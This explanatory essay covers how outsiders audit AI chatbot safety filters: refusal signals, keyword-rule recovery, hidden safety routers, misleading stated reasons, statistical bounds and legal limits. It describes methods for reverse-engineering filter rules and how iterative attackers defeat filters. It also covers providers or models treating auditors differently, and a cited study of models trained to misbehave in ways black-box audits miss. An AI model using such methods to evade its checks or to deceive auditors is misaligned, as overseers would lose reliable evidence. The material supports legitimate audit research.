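A language model writes text, but the software around it sets the status code, a number indicating whether a request succeeded. A refusal that arrives as an error code therefore involves something outside the model. Dai and colleagues found that DeepSeek's API, when asked to repeat a Wikipedia page, often refused with error 400 and the message "Content Exists Risk". It refused some English pages in ordinary sentences instead, so DeepSeek probably has at least two refusal mechanisms. GPT-5 also refused in both ways, while GPT-4.1 refused only in prose. GPT-5's error message, which began "Invalid prompt: we've limited access to this content for safety reasons", was not in OpenAI's API documentation.

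These codes don't show whether a filter read the request or the answer. The words "invalid prompt" suggest that it read the request, but error labels can be wrong. DeepSeek's error had the type "invalid_request_error", even though the researchers had formatted their requests correctly. A label also helps only if the provider uses different labels for different layers.

An answer that appears on screen and then vanishes or breaks off with an error is nearly as good a clue, provided this happens repeatedly and isn't a network fault. It indicates that the model had begun to answer and something else intervened. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT did this with certain names. Willison (2024) lists six: David Mayer, Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. He adds that the problem affected the consumer apps but not the API. If OpenAI had trained the behaviour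 into its models, it would probably have shown up in the API, so both clues suggest a separate filter in the apps.

It is harder to tell whether that filter checked the question or the answer. According to 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'*, a chat ended if the name appeared anywhere in the prompt. But an answer to such a prompt will usually repeat the name, so either kind of filter could have ended the chat. A better test would use a prompt that describes one of these people without naming them. If ChatGPT began its answer and broke off where the name should come, the filter must have been checking the answer.

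OpenAI later confirmed part of this, saying that internal privacy tools had flagged "David Mayer", according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Mind Matters. That supports the inference that a separate tool was involved. It doesn't explain the other five names, although Willison notes that many of them belong to people who had complained that ChatGPT defamed them.

### The same model without the provider's filters

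When a provider publishes a model's weights, researchers can run the model themselves and compare it with the hosted service. Lipphardt and colleagues did this with DeepSeek V3, but their paper contradicts itself about the result. The abstract reports that soft moderation was 15.2% higher, in relative terms, when they ran the model locally than when they used DeepSeek's API. The detailed results show the reverse:

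| | DeepSeek's API | Local copy |
|---|---|---|
| Soft moderation | 26.8% | 23.2% |
| Hard moderation | 3.5% | 4% |

The detailed results are more likely to be right, because other figures in the paper agree with them. On Chinese religious statements, for example, the API restricted 41.4% of answers and the local copy about 24%. An extra filter also would not easily explain the abstract's version, since adding one shouldn't make a service less evasive.

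If the detailed results are right, the local copy produced soft moderation almost as often as the API did, so the weights alone can account for most of it. The remaining 3.6 percentage points may come from a filter around the hosted model, as Lipphardt and colleagues suggest. They could also come from hidden instructions or different settings, since the study used each side's defaults, which may not match. The hard moderation results are evidence against a large effect from a blocking filter. The study counted error messages that delivered refusals as hard moderation, so a filter that often returned "Content Exists Risk" should have pushed the API's figure above the local one.

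A filter that acts on only a few subjects can still go unnoticed in an average. The gap of about 17 points on Chinese religious statements would fit such a filter. But the paper presents that set as one of those where models disagreed most, and picking out extreme cases tends to exaggerate differences.

*R1dacted* (2025) used a different host instead of a local copy, sending DeepSeek-V3 on Microsoft's Azure service 10,030 prompts that had produced censored answers from R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model. V3 still gave some censored answers, though much less often than R1. Some were refusals, mostly about the Tiananmen Square massacre, and others were stock passages praising China that didn't answer the question. Microsoft has little reason to add such passages, so they probably come from the model's weights. The lower rate is less informative because the researchers chose prompts that R1 had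 censored, and almost any other model would censor fewer of them.

A local test can show that the weights are enough to produce a refusal, but the refusal on the hosted service may still have come from a filter that stopped the same request before it reached the model.

Dai and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, assembling a service from its parts. They couldn't test ChatGPT's web page automatically, so they emulated it by counting a Wikipedia page as refused if either the GPT model refused it or OpenAI's moderation endpoint flagged it. Earlier research had suggested that ChatGPT combines the two in this way. GPT-5 refused 1.2% of requests and the endpoint flagged 2.4%, so at least half of the emulated refusals depend on the assumption that ChatGPT uses that endpoint with those thresholds. Pasting a few dozen of the flagged pages into ChatGPT would be an easy way to check this.

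### Mismatched answers and response times

Sometimes a filter seems to have acted on one part of an answer but not another. In *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization*, Richter (2026) asked chatbots 73 harmless science questions, worded so that a good answer should include numbers. ChatGPT's text scored zero for numerical detail on more than half of them. Yet 92% of its answers included images, which were often correct and more informative than the text. Richter infers that something removed details from the text after the model generated it.

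That is possible, but there are simpler explanations. The images may have come from a web search or a separate tool, in which case they were never part of the same draft as the text. The questions didn't ask for numbers, and the scoring ignored numbers written as words, such as "fifty percent". One of the zeros was for a question about the strength of steel, a subject that a safety filter is unlikely to restrict. Richter could have repeated the questions and explicitly asked for figures. If ChatGPT then supplied them, it had probably left them out for brevity.

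A fast reply can mean that a filter stopped the request before the model started writing, or just that the answer was short. In Lipphardt and colleagues' tests, restricted answers took a median of 3.29 seconds and other answers 6.00 seconds, which the researchers suggest may reflect early-stage filtering. But the restricted answers were also much shorter, with a median of 398 characters compared with 906, and the researchers acknowledge that refusals and evasions are usually short.

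A simple calculation shows that length could explain the whole difference. Suppose every answer takes 1.17 seconds to start and then arrives at about 187 characters per second:

- Restricted answers: 1.17 + 398/187 ≈ 3.3 seconds
- Other answers: 1.17 + 906/187 ≈ 6.0 seconds

The calculation shows that the medians can be explained without an early filter. It doesn't prove that there was no such filter, because two numbers can always be fitted in this way.

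The figures also pool several models. Claude 3.5 Haiku restricted the most answers and took 4.4 seconds on average, while DeepSeek's API took 24.6. A fast model that restricts many answers will make restricted answers look fast in the pooled data, even if restriction has no effect on its speed.

A better test would measure the time until the first word appears, using one model and one location. If ordinary answers never started in under a second and certain refusals always arrived within a fifth of a second, an input filter would be the most likely explanation. A slow refusal would be harder to interpret, since the filter might run only after the answer is finished or might be slow itself.

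### Recovering keyword rules

Auditors have had more success working out a filter's rules when it matches exact words. Citizen Lab's *Missing Links* (2023) examined eight search platforms available in China, including Baidu, Weibo and Microsoft's Bing. It found more than 60,000 rules that removed some or all results when a query contained particular words.

The researchers first had to recognise censorship. Some platforms signalled it, but others left out results, which looks the same as a search with no matches. They solved this by building queries that should always return something. On Bing, for instance, they searched for pages containing either "microsoft" or the text under test. If that search came back empty, the text had triggered a rule.

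They then had to find the part of the text responsible, which is easy to get wrong. In 2022, after a heated conversation between Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau, and President Xi Jinping, a journalist discovered that Weibo was censoring searches for "potato". Citizen Lab explains that Weibo censored the English word because it contains "pot", slang for marijuana, but the journalist attributed the censorship to Trudeau's Chinese nickname, which means "little potato".

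An auditor can isolate an exact-match rule because adding more text to a blocked text never unblocks it. Suppose a single keyword causes a platform to block a 1,000-character article. The auditor can test the first 500 characters, then a longer or shorter opening depending on the result, halving the remaining range each time. About 10 tests locate the end of the keyword, and 10 more locate its beginning. The auditor can then check the recovered rule on new text. If the keyword is "pot", the platform should also block "teapot".

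Rules with several keywords can take different forms. Citizen Lab illustrates this with a rule made up of "Xi", "Jinping" and "gif":

| Query | Keywords in any order | Keywords in this order | In this order, without overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping gif | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| gif of Xi Jinping | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
| Xi Jinpingif | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed |

An auditor who tried only the first query could not tell the three forms apart. Citizen Lab assumed that order mattered, because ordered rules can also represent unordered ones. A rule that matches three keywords in any order is equivalent to six rules that each require a particular order. The method finds only the rules that some test text triggers, so the platforms may have had many more than 60,000.

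The names that stopped ChatGPT also look like entries on a list. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reports that OpenAI quietly fixed "David Mayer" while several other names still caused an error. Removing one entry from a list is simple, whereas retraining a classifier to accept one name would probably affect others. OpenAI's statement about privacy tools is consistent with a list but doesn't confirm that there was one. People outside the company also can't tell how long any such list was, because users found only the names they happened to try.

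This search is unreliable for learned classifiers because they can respond to combinations of words. Filter B might block a question about poison but allow it once the word "control" is added, and a blocked text can split into two halves that are both allowed. An auditor can still find out which words matter in a particular text. LIME, a common tool for this, varies the text many times and fits a simple model to the filter's decisions, but that model describes only inputs close to the original.

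Citizen Lab had not seen machine learning used for real-time political censorship. It thought this was probably because such a system would have to raise few false alarms and understand each day what was sensitive. Its success at inferring filtering rules is therefore a poor guide to what auditors can expect from chatbots whose providers use trained classifiers.

### Redirection to another model

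When a service passes a request to a different model, the user sees no refusal and may attribute a change in tone or quality to the original model.

On September 2, 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would route sensitive conversations to reasoning models. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, by lex-au, reports that on September 27 an investigation on X showed from the app's technical data that ChatGPT was already sending some messages to a model called "gpt-5-chat-safety". The next day, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that OpenAI was testing a safety router that could switch models for a single message, and said that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

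The users were right that a router existed. Their evidence was a model's name in the data, which is much stronger than an impression that the answers had changed, because new hidden instructions to the old model could also have changed the tone. Turley did not give the router's rule, beyond saying that it covered "sensitive and emotional topics". The Decoder points out that this was broader than the "acute distress" OpenAI had described earlier in the month. The plan had been public for weeks, but users had to find out for themselves that it had started and how widely it applied.

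Anthropic's launch of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 shows how much harder the task is without such data. The company's own documentation, rather than testing, revealed its original plan to weaken answers about frontier AI development. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) traces the outcry to a paragraph, in a 319-page document, that described the intervention as "not visible to the user". Anthropic estimated that the intervention would affect about 0.03% of traffic. At that rate, a random sample of 1,000 requests would have a 26% chance of including at least one affected request.

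Comparing Fable 5 with Mythos 5 could have revealed the weakened answers. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the two have the same weights, but Mythos 5 is for vetted partners and has some safeguards lifted. If Mythos 5 consistently gave better answers to the same requests, the safeguards would be the likely cause. Ordinary outsiders couldn't run this test because they had no access to Mythos 5.

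The same document contains an example of observational equivalence. On cybersecurity tests, Fable 5 performs about as well as the older Opus 4.8 because its classifiers detect the requests and pass them to Opus 4.8. Someone who saw only the scores could reasonably conclude that Fable 5 was no better at cybersecurity than Opus 4.8.

After a visible switch replaced the hidden safeguard, outsiders no longer had to guess whether a safeguard had acted. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* states that Claude's apps label each redirected answer with the model that wrote it. When that page was written, biology and chemistry requests went to Opus 5 and offensive cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, so the label also indicates which kind of classifier acted. Billing can also help identify the classifier, because Anthropic charges for a block that comes before any output if the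 biology classifier caused it, but not if the cybersecurity classifier did. These clues are useful only as long as Anthropic keeps these routing and billing rules and documents them.

### Stated reasons and the bouncer problem

Many refusals come with a reason, which would settle the question if auditors could rely on it. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, argue that they can't. They compare an online service to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but gives each of them a different, acceptable reason. The argument has five premises:

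1. The service is remote. Users can send an input and receive a decision with a reason, but they can't inspect the program.
2. The program may use legitimate features, which the provider is willing to mention, and hidden ones, which it isn't.
3. Users can check that a reason is true of their own case and fits the decision. The bouncer can't blame white shoes if the guest is wearing black ones.
4. A real explanation has to hold generally, so that everyone in white shoes is turned away. A user who sees one decision can't check this.
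5. For any single decision, the provider can invent a rule that uses only legitimate features and gives the same result, then present that rule as the reason. Such rules are easy to find. For a yes-or-no decision, exactly half of all possible rules based on legitimate features agree with it.

So a user can never detect a lie by examining a single reason, however carefully. The third premise is stricter than real life, where reasons are often vague and hard to check. This strengthens the argument, because a provider that can deceive users under strict conditions can deceive them more easily under loose ones.

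Comparing several decisions can expose a false explanation. If a bouncer turns away one guest for wearing white shoes but admits another who is wearing them, the shoes can't be the whole reason. Le Merrer and Trédan call two inputs an incoherent pair if they have the same legitimate features but lead to different decisions. They prove that any program whose decisions depend on hidden features has at least one such pair, and that a program using only legitimate features has none.

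Finding a pair may take many attempts. To estimate how many, the researchers trained 30 small neural networks on data on 1,000 German bank customers to predict who was a bad credit risk. They treated four features as hidden: employment, age, foreign status, and a combined feature for sex and marital status. They then swapped these features between customers and left everything else unchanged. Swapping all four changed the decision in 4.25% of cases, and swapping only sex and marital status changed it in 0.27%.

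If each test has a probability p of finding an incoherent pair, the chance of finding none in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 99% confidence, the paper gives 160 pairs when a user swaps all four features and 2,555 when they swap only sex and marital status. Those numbers correspond to 99.9% confidence, and about 107 and 1,704 pairs would be enough for 99%. One person who has been refused credit is unlikely to collect even 107 pairs, but an organisation could collect enough with a script if the service doesn't limit its queries or treat it differently from other users.

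The proof assumes that the same input always gets the same decision. This is often untrue of chatbots, so an auditor would have to run both prompts many times and compare the refusal rates. Prompts are also harder to match than bank records, as the word-swapping tests of moderation services showed.

A chatbot's stated reason for a refusal can be false without any intent to deceive, because the model that writes the refusal may have no record of what triggered it, and training can teach the model to produce plausible excuses. Dai and colleagues treat such reasons as language that models have been trained to use, and they found problems with several of them. GPT models sometimes cited copyright when they refused to repeat a Wikipedia page, although Wikipedia's licences allow copying with attribution. GPT-5 refused to repeat the page "Tech bro", saying that the page contained recent claims it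 couldn't verify, but it repeated many other pages about events after its training data ended.

These cases are close to incoherent pairs, but the pages differ in more than their dates. They are good evidence that recency alone doesn't explain the refusals. To test whether recency plays any part, an auditor could change only the dates on one page so that the events fall before the end of the training data, then send GPT-5 the original and the edited version 50 times each. If it refused both equally often, recency would probably not be the reason, but the auditor would still have to find the actual one.

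## Whether an audit can show that a fault is absent

"We tested the filter and found no fault, so it has none" is a tempting conclusion, but it depends on four premises:

1. The tests cover the requests that matter.
2. The service treats the auditor like any other user.
3. The judge would have recognised a fault.
4. The filter has not changed since the test.

Auditors can estimate a judge's errors by checking its verdicts by hand, and they can repeat a test after an update. It is harder for them to establish that their tests covered what matters and that they received the same service as ordinary users.

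### The bound after zero failures

Suppose a filter lets through a fraction p of the forbidden prompts in a sampling frame. If an auditor draws n of these prompts at random and the tests are independent, the probability of seeing no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ.

By convention, the auditor rules out any p that would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. The largest p that remains satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

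Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

| Tests without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures this would allow in 1 million similar requests |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | about 100,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

A 95% upper bound of 1% on the failure rate means that if the true rate were 1% or more, at least 95% of identical audits would have found a failure. It does not mean that there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 1%, and it is not an estimate of the rate, which may be zero. An auditor would need about 3 million clean tests to support a claim of less than one failure in a million at the same confidence level.

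Several common shortcuts make the bound look tighter than it is. If the 300 tests are 60 prompts run five times each, and every run of a prompt gives the same result, the auditor has 60 independent tests and a bound of 5%. If the judge recognises only 80% of failures, the bound for 300 tests rises from 1% to 1.25%. If the prompts are spread evenly over ten topics, each topic has 30 tests, so the bound for any single topic is about 10%.

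Suppose an auditor finds three failures in 300 prompts, the provider fixes them, and the same prompts then produce no failures. The 1% bound doesn't apply to this retest, because the provider may have fixed the filter for those prompts and little else. To apply the bound, the auditor needs a new random sample of prompts.

### Requests outside the sample

The bound on the failure rate applies only to the pool of prompts the auditor sampled from, and that pool can be narrow in ways its makers don't notice. UK AISI, a British government institute that tests AI systems, examined whether 17 text models disclose that they are AI when a user asks. The wording of the question explained 26% to 37% of the variation in their responses, while the choice of model explained 10% to 18%. The institute warns that narrow sets of synthetic questions give a misleading picture. The study did not test filters,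 but an auditor who writes 300 forbidden requests in one style should expect the same problem. If the filter blocks all 300, the result applies only to requests written in that style.

Realistic prompts are hard to get. In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) point out that inputs such as patient records and job applications are sensitive and legally protected, and that every query to a commercial API costs money. Casper and colleagues write that an AI system accepts too many inputs for anyone to understand it fully by testing, so auditors have to guess which inputs are relevant.

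If one forbidden prompt in 10,000 gets through a filter, an auditor who tests 300 at random has only a 3% chance of finding one that does. An attacker can instead learn from each refusal and try whatever seems most promising. A filter could therefore pass every random test of ordinary size and still fail against most determined attackers. GAO's investigators, for example, got usable attack plans from all four platforms they tested.

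An audit has to sample attackers to bound the risk from them. If 30 people with similar skills each spent a day trying to defeat a filter and none succeeded, the auditor could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 10% of such people would succeed in a day. This test is expensive, and it supports only a weak claim that doesn't cover people with more skill or time.

Some faults appear only under conditions that an auditor has no reason to try. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to misbehave only in narrow circumstances, and black-box audits rarely detected the behaviour.

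### Special treatment for auditors

A provider could recognise an audit by its accounts, by prompts copied from a public benchmark, or by an unusual run of similar requests. It could then filter those requests more strictly, or correct individual answers, without changing the service for other users. Official audits are easier to recognise because regulators generally have to announce them. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) describes how a social media company could switch to a fairer moderation model during an audit and switch back afterwards.

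The provider may need to change very few answers. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many for an audit that compares two groups. With 200 queries per group, changing one answer moves that group's rate by half a percentage point, so a provider can hide a one-point gap by changing two of the 400 answers. In a test for failures, the provider only has to change the failures, which would be about three answers if the filter fails 1% of the time and the auditor sends 300 prompts.

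An auditor can look for such changes by sending some of the prompts again through a route that the provider doesn't connect with the audit, such as an ordinary user's account. Suppose the provider altered 20 of 1,000 answers and the auditor rechecks 50 at random. Each recheck has a 2% chance of hitting an altered answer, so the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − 20/1,000)⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

With 150 rechecks, it would be about 95%. Godinot and colleagues include a factor q in their version of this formula for the chance that a recheck goes unrecognised:

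1 − (1 − q × m/n)ᵏ

Here m is the number of altered answers, n the number of answers in the audit, and k the number of rechecks. If q is 80%, the 64% falls to about 55%.

The formula holds only if an honest service gives the same answer by both routes, and chatbots often don't. If chance changed the result for 5% of prompts, 50 rechecks would produce two or three mismatches without any manipulation, while the 20 altered answers would add only about one. The auditor would therefore need to run each prompt several times by both routes, and even a reliable difference could come from the account or the interface rather than from manipulation.

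In the best-documented case of a company adapting to its investigators, Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to find scam ads in its public ad library, according to a 2025 Reuters report cited by Godinot and colleagues. Meta then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the ads they turned up. The regulators saw fewer scam ads, and Meta avoided the cost of checking advertisers systematically. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues mention two other cases, in which researchers working with Meta received inconsistent data or studied a Facebook algorithm that behaved differently before and during the study. Those discrepancies don't show that Meta intended to deceive the researchers.

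Neither paper documents a provider deceiving auditors of an AI safety filter, so such deception is possible but not an established practice. Anthropic's abandoned plan for Fable 5 shows that a provider could weaken selected answers without any visible sign, but the plan targeted answers on a particular subject, not auditors.

A model may treat users unequally even if the provider never decided that it should. *User awareness in frontier models*, by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, reports that some coding tools put the user's email address into the model's context, and that models can recognise some authors from their writing style alone. Models could be less suspicious of potentially harmful requests when the user appeared to be a well-known AI researcher or a member of certain AI organisations. An auditor whom the model recognised might therefore record failures that ordinary users would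 not encounter. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that the effects varied between models and individuals and were small on average. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user, but newer ones no longer do, so the effect is harder to spot.

### Using knowledge that the provider lacks

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues studied whether auditors can detect manipulation by comparing a provider's answers with what the auditors already know about the task. For example, an auditor might have a collection of posts that a moderation filter should clearly allow. If the provider's answers contain too many errors on these posts, the auditor suspects the provider altered them.

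The researchers assume that the provider sees all the audit queries at once and knows that they belong to an audit. They also assume that the auditor's knowledge is accurate enough never to make an honest provider look dishonest. They prove that, under these assumptions, the auditor's knowledge offers no protection if it is public, because a provider that knows which answers the auditor would find plausible can give answers that look both plausible and fair. The auditor's labelled data therefore have to stay private.

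In simulated audits, researchers trained models to predict employment from US census data and to label photos of celebrities, then altered the answers to hide differences between groups. A provider could hide a gap of 10 to 20 percentage points before the auditor's check would flag the manipulation. The unaltered models got roughly 10% to 20% of cases wrong, so altered answers could pass as ordinary mistakes.

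Larger audits, of up to 5,000 queries, reduced the unfairness a provider could hide to almost nothing in only one of the four cases the researchers plotted. The task in that case was to recognise whether someone was smiling, and little could be hidden because models rarely get this wrong. In the other three cases, some unfairness remained hidden however many queries the auditor sent.

This defence is even weaker against a provider that hides under-blocking. Suppose the auditor's private answer key lists 300 prompts that the filter should block. A deceptive provider can block all 300 when the auditor tests them. These altered answers are correct, so comparing them with the key cannot reveal the deception. The paper has a similar theoretical result: if the auditor's labels are themselves perfectly fair, the chance of detecting a provider that fakes fairness is zero.

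Adding harmless prompts would help the auditor detect whether a provider has made its filter stricter across the board for the audit, because the filter would probably block some of those prompts too. To detect more selective changes, the auditor needs evidence of what other users received.

### Hiding the audit in a larger set

Godinot and colleagues propose an "oblivious" audit, in which the provider knows that an audit is happening but not which answers count. It has three steps:

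1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large set of candidate queries.
2. The provider answers all of them and commits to the answers with a cryptographic digest, a kind of fingerprint that would reveal any later change.
3. The auditor draws a random subset and retrieves those answers by private information retrieval, a technique for fetching items from a database without its owner learning which ones.

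Because the provider can't tell which answers the auditor will use, it has to alter answers throughout the candidate set. It also has to remove more of the gap than it would in an ordinary audit, in case the random subset looks worse than the full set.

The researchers calculated how likely an auditor would be to catch a provider that hid half the gap between two groups. In each case, the candidate set was twice the size of the audit, and the auditor had 50 independently verified answers:

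| Prediction and groups compared | Answers altered, ordinary audit | Answers altered, oblivious audit | Chance of detection, ordinary audit | Chance of detection, oblivious audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending, by race | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| Credit card default, by gender | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| Hate speech, by language | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The result for hate speech is the closest to a filter audit and the least encouraging. The gap was only 0.8 percentage points and the smaller language group made up 8% of the texts, so the provider had to alter only 26 of 36,450 answers. The chance of detection nearly doubled but remained below 3%.

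An oblivious audit would help even less with a claim of zero failures. Suppose a filter fails on 1% of prompts. To hide this in an ordinary audit of 300 prompts, the provider has to alter about three answers. If the auditor secretly draws the 300 prompts from a set of 600, the provider has to alter about six. Either way, 1% of the answers are false, so 50 rechecks that the provider doesn't recognise have the same chance of finding one, about 40%.

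The method also requires the provider to take part, so the researchers assume that a regulator can impose it, which an independent outsider can't do. Because the candidate set isn't secret, a provider could still improve its answers to every request in the set while treating other requests differently. Letting auditors submit encrypted queries directly to the model would avoid this, but Godinot and colleagues consider it too slow and restrictive for now.

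A provider could also corrupt an audit through the auditors. Biswas and colleagues consider audits in which many organisations, such as hospitals and employers, test a model with private queries and share only the totals. In one simulation, a model labelled comments about Christians and Muslims as toxic at rates 23 percentage points apart. Two dishonest participants out of 22 were enough to make the model pass as fair. The researchers' defence gives less weight to any participant whose reports are inconsistent with its own earlier ones. With this defence, no model with a moderate or large gap passed, even when 49% of the participants were dishonest. But the method assumes the provider can't tell audit queries from ordinary traffic.

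### The argument for deeper access

Casper and colleagues argue that these problems follow from black-box access itself. Outsiders cannot test a filter separately from the model, and their results depend on the inputs they happened to choose. A developer that knows the tests can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

With the model's weights, auditors can calculate how small changes to an input affect the output and use this to search for failures much more efficiently. They can also retrain a copy to see whether dangerous abilities are merely suppressed. If a model withstands these stronger attacks, that is better evidence of safety than a clean result on ordinary prompts. Auditors can use documents and the company's own test results to decide where to look.

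Companies often object that such access could leak valuable secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could run any analysis they like on the company's computers without being able to copy the model, or work in secure rooms under legal obligations.

Critics of deeper access have three main replies, one of which concerns independence. Biswas and colleagues treat the answers an auditor collects as the only trustworthy evidence, because outsiders can't verify what a provider reports about itself. Auditors inside a company may also lose their distance from it. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with a right to publish and access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, told Krywko that this was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture." Anthropic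 would also keep the right to redact sensitive information, though Amodei says it could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

Deeper access also requires more staff and more cooperation from the developer. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team. He adds that even a million documents are useless unless auditors can talk to the people who wrote them. A few researchers with ordinary accounts can run a black-box audit.

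The strongest reply, at least for safety filters, is that users interact with a complete service. An auditor who studies a model's weights in a secure room learns nothing about how the service treats a new account in Poland or a conversation with a long history. While lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google argued more broadly that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than reading its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated.

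These replies are good reasons to keep testing from the outside, but they don't show that outside tests are enough. An auditor with both kinds of access could send prompts from ordinary accounts and then check the provider's logs to see what happened to each prompt.

### What inside evidence would settle

Different kinds of inside evidence would answer different questions about a clean result:

| Evidence | What it could settle | What would remain open |
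|---|---|---|
| Logs of filter decisions | Which component acted, and whether test accounts got the same filter as other accounts | Whether requests that the filter allowed were harmful, unless someone reads them |
| Scores and thresholds | Whether the filter blocked the test prompts easily or only just | How it would score prompts that nobody has tried |
| The detailed written policy | Whether a given answer counts as a fault | Whether the filter follows the policy |
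| The company's internal tests | Which weaknesses the company already knows about | Weaknesses that it never looked for or left out of its records |

Scores would be especially useful after a test with no failures, because an auditor who sees only that every prompt was blocked can't tell how close any of them came to getting through. Suppose a filter blocks any prompt that scores above 0.5, and it blocks all 300 forbidden prompts in a test. If the lowest score among them is 0.93, the filter has a wide margin on this kind of prompt. If 40 of them scored between 0.50 and 0.55, slightly different wording might well have got some of them through.

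This evidence would not prove that a filter has no faults, because logs and internal tests also cover a limited set of requests. But it would make it much easier to rule out particular explanations for a clean result, such as that the auditor received special treatment or that the filter only narrowly passed.

Casper and colleagues propose matching the level of access to the level of scrutiny that an audit needs, and want auditors to state which level they had. Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Multiplicity*, analyse what auditors could detect at four levels of disclosure. They consider two ways for a company to get a result it wants from a prediction model without making the model noticeably less accurate:

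| What the auditor receives | Company edits the finished model | Company trains many models and picks the most convenient |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation and outputs | Undetected | Undetected |
| The above, plus black-box testing | Undetected | Undetected |
| The above, plus training data and code | Detected | Undetected |
| The above, plus a plan registered in advance | Detected | Detected |

An auditor with the code and data still can't detect that a company picked a convenient model, because that code and data do produce the chosen model. The auditor also has to know which models the company planned to consider before seeing the results. Similarly, a safety filter provider that knew the test prompts could train 50 versions of a classifier and release the one that happened to pass. Rechecking through ordinary accounts wouldn't reveal this, since every user would get the same classifier.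 New, unpublished prompts would be a better check.

### Auditors hired by the companies

Some outside auditors may soon get more access. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a White House accord on AI safety that calls for third-party evaluation. On December 3 they agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by the end of the year, in the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also committed to minimum internal standards for their safety controls by January 31, 2027, and aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by then.

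The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The accord did not name any auditors (Human Resources Director, 2026, *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too*).

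A company that chooses and pays its auditor can favour one that asks few questions. Krywko reports that there is no standard yet for a rigorous AI audit, so readers would have little basis for telling a thorough audit from a superficial one. Commercial auditors have raised the problem themselves. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), one auditor calls for rules to stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assessments and could gain from stricter requirements, but that doesn't make the concern less reasonable.

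A clean report from a hired auditor can support a claim about a safety filter only if readers know how the auditor chose the prompts, whether the tests ran through ordinary accounts, which logs and scores the auditor saw, and what the company removed before publication. The report must also cover the filter. The controls that the White House described in December focus on models' alignment and on keeping models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. An auditor could examine those controls without testing whether a chatbot refuses harmless medical questions.

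## Law, terms of service and access

An independent auditor usually has no agreement with the provider beyond the standard terms of service, which may forbid the test. A US provider that objects can sue under computer access law, copyright rules on bypassing technical protections, or contract law. It can also close the auditor's account, which is the more common risk and requires no court action.

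### Computer-access law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, forbids accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges, and companies that suffer losses can sue. For years, courts disagreed about whether breaking a website's terms of service also broke this law.

Christian Sandvig, lead author of *Auditing Algorithms*, and other researchers sued in 2016 to find out whether breaking a website's terms of service violates the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Some of them planned to test job sites for discrimination by creating fictitious profiles, which the sites' terms prohibited. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal district court in Washington held that breaking such terms would not violate the CFAA, and dismissed the case because the researchers no longer risked prosecution. The ruling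 does not bind other courts.

A year later, the Supreme Court narrowed the law nationwide in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant had been paid to search a licence plate database. The Court held that he had not exceeded his access, because he was entitled to use the database, even though his department forbade searches for private purposes. Under the Court's test, users exceed their access only if they enter a part of the computer that is off limits to them. The Court left open whether a contract can make part of a computer off limits or only a technical barrier can.

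An auditor who logs in with a valid account and sends forbidden prompts therefore probably does not violate the CFAA. An auditor who continues after the provider has withdrawn access is in a weaker position. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court found that a company violated the Act by continuing to collect data after Facebook had told it to stop. Opening a second account after a ban may carry more legal risk than sending forbidden prompts from the first.

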